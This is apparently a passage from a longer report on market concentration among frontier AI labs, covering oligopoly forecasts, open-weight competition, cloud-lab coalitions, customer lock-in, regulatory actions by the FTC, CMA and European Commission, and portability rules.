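Nathan Lambert, on Interconnects, expects the frontier labs to become an oligopoly like today's cloud market, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead. He thinks labs gain a lot from integration, because they can design the model, the software around it and the machines that run it to work together, while companies that host an open-weight model have to make it work in many different settings. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years.

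The comparison with cloud computing holds only if AI products also make it hard for customers to leave, and there is still little evidence that they do. Vipra and Korinek saw signs of a duopoly in 2023, when Microsoft and Google both priced AI in their office software at $30 per user per month. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were still adding business customers despite Microsoft and Google's head start.

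### A model layer that open weights keep cheap

Economists call a market contestable if newcomers can enter and leave without losing much money. Even a company with no rivals then has to keep its prices low, because high prices would attract a competitor. Frontier training isn't contestable, since a developer can't recover what it spent on a failed model. Hosting an open-weight model comes much closer, because the host pays nothing for training, can rent chips by the hour and can stop at any time. Such hosts limit how much frontier developers can charge, and the limit falls as open-weight models catch up.

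Lambert expects developers of open-weight models to eventually stop trying to match the most advanced models, perhaps because their revenue won't cover the growing cost of research. Companies would then choose an open-weight model that is good enough for a particular job and keep it for years. He thinks this part of the market will be worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but split into small shares among many companies.

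The cost may be easier to bear in China. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, points out that most of the computing behind a leading model goes on research rather than the final training run. China's leading developers publish their models, so they can learn from one another's research instead of each paying for all of it. In terms of the example, sharing lowers every developer's fixed costs, so more of them can survive. The limit on what American companies can charge for their frontier models therefore also depends heavily on Chinese companies continuing to publish their work.

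This outcome can exist alongside Lambert's oligopoly, with a few integrated companies selling the best agents and many hosts competing to sell everything else. The balance depends on how much work needs the best model.

### Coalitions of cloud companies and labs

In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen expect competition between coalitions: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with its own lab. They think cloud companies can offer their partners cheap computing by depreciating chips slowly, which lets the labs sell tokens cheaply while customers build their systems around the labs' models. The cloud companies would later profit by selling those customers storage, databases and security.

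They describe three ways this could end:

- Models keep improving with more computing, and the companies that built the most capacity stay ahead.
- Models stop improving much, but customers find it too hard to leave, so the coalitions keep them even when rivals are better or cheaper.
- Models stop improving much, and common standards let customers switch, so the early subsidies waste money but do no lasting harm.

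In October 2025 they considered lasting lock-in the most likely outcome. They compared it with Google's search engine, which kept its dominance partly through default settings, although users could switch with one click. A company that has built its software, security checks and staff training around one AI supplier has much more to redo if it switches. Newer technology doesn't necessarily help a challenger either, because existing suppliers can buy the same chips and pass the improvement on to their customers.

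Events in 2026 have weakened the forecast. Models kept improving quickly, so customers still had strong reasons to compare suppliers. Kshirsagar and Chen saw no strong movement towards standards, but the major labs have adopted the Model Context Protocol, and many providers accept requests in OpenAI's API format.

The coalitions have also become less exclusive, since Anthropic and OpenAI each rent computing power from several competing companies. A cloud company that shares a lab with its competitors has less to gain from locking customers into that lab's models. The mechanism could still work for Google, which doesn't need a partner.

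### What customers gain and lose

Integration benefits customers. It can remove one of the margins in a chain of suppliers, and a company that controls both the model and the agent can fix problems in how the two work together. Customers also have only one supplier to deal with when something goes wrong.

Customers who choose a cheaper integrated supplier may pay more later if leaving is expensive. Suppose a company pays separate suppliers $10 million a year for AI, and an integrated supplier offers the same for $8.5 million. After three years the company has saved $4.5 million. If leaving would then cost $6 million, the supplier could charge up to $6 million more in total than its rivals before the company would gain by moving, which could leave the company $1.5 million worse off overall. If leaving cost only $2 million, the company would still be at least $2.5 million better off.

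Having fewer independent suppliers also creates risks that no customer can remove alone. Vipra and Korinek warn that if many industries rely on one model, its errors and security flaws spread to all of them, and its owner can put dependent businesses at risk by withdrawing access. They see safety arguments both for and against concentration. Labs under pressure from rivals may skimp on testing, and governments can monitor a few labs more easily than many. But a dominant lab would have more money to build powerful models quickly, and more influence over its regulators.

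### What regulators have done

Regulators have studied AI partnerships but mostly left them alone. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 3–0 to order information from the companies involved in the largest ones. FTC staff later warned that the deals Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had made with AI developers could make it harder for a developer to change cloud company and could give the cloud company access to sensitive information (FTC, 2025).

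The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and at Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. By March 2025 it had concluded that none of them qualified for a merger investigation.

Bundling has attracted more attention, especially at Microsoft. The FTC opened a broad investigation of the company in late 2024, demanding data about its AI operations, and continued it under the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026 the FTC had also sent questions to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It wanted to know whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of business computing with its cloud software and AI products, including Copilot, but demands for information don't restrict what a company can do.

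The CMA has new powers to set rules for companies that it gives "strategic market status". In 2025 its inquiry into cloud computing recommended investigating whether to give Microsoft and Amazon that status. On 31 March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies to lower the fees for moving data out, make switching easier and work better with other clouds. The law firm Steptoe welcomed this approach, while Macfarlanes asked in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* whether the CMA was using its powers too little.

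The CMA opened a case on Microsoft's business software in May, with a decision due in February 2027 (The Next Web, *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*). In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA attributes Microsoft's strength partly to commercial practices that discourage switching, and plans to look into whether other AI tools can compete fairly with Copilot.

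The CMA also has a consumer protection investigation into whether Microsoft misled Microsoft 365 customers when it added Copilot and raised the price. The concern is that Microsoft obscured a cheaper plan without Copilot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

The European Union has gone furthest. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to come under the Act. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that the two companies have six months to make it easier for customers to move their data and to let them switch between software services offered through the clouds. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual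 turnover. The Commission is still examining whether the Act suits cloud computing.

Narayanan and Kapur complained in July that competition authorities were concentrating on the lower layers of the stack. The CMA's Microsoft case partly addresses that criticism because it covers office software and Copilot. But none of these measures covers what customers build up inside OpenAI's or Anthropic's own products, such as an agent's memories and instructions.

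### Rules on portability and interoperability

Portability rules would let customers take their data and settings to another supplier, and interoperability rules would require different companies' products to work together. Narayanan and Kapur want governments to set such rules early and to make suppliers disclose how much it costs to leave. Changing the rules becomes much harder once thousands of companies have built their work around one supplier's agents. In the earlier example, a rule that cut the cost of leaving from $6 million to $2 million would save the customer up to $4 million.

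Vipra and Korinek suggest that regulators review integration more strictly, collect cost data to detect predatory pricing, and perhaps treat frontier developers like public utilities, with rules on prices and equal access. As a last resort, governments could break up the companies by function.

Those proposals suit a natural monopoly better than the 2026 market, where several labs were cutting prices. Any rule also adds a fixed cost. If complying costs $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a developer with sales of $200 million would spend 25%. Vipra and Korinek recognise this problem, and regulators could reduce it by exempting small companies.

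AI agents are also harder to move between suppliers than files. A company can export its documents and conversations, but another supplier's agent may not be able to use what the first one learned from them. A rule requiring portability now might impose a format that soon goes out of date. Exporting an agent's memories could expose confidential information about employees and clients.

If profits from lock-in pay for training, making it easier to switch could reduce the number of developers. In the table at the start of this section, four developers each earn $2.6 million a day, enough to cover fixed costs of $2 million. If easier switching cut those profits by a quarter, each would earn about $1.9 million, which is less than its fixed costs, and one would have to leave. Customers could then move freely between three suppliers instead of being tied to one of four. They may still be better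 off, especially if they can also use open-weight hosts, which have no training costs to recover.
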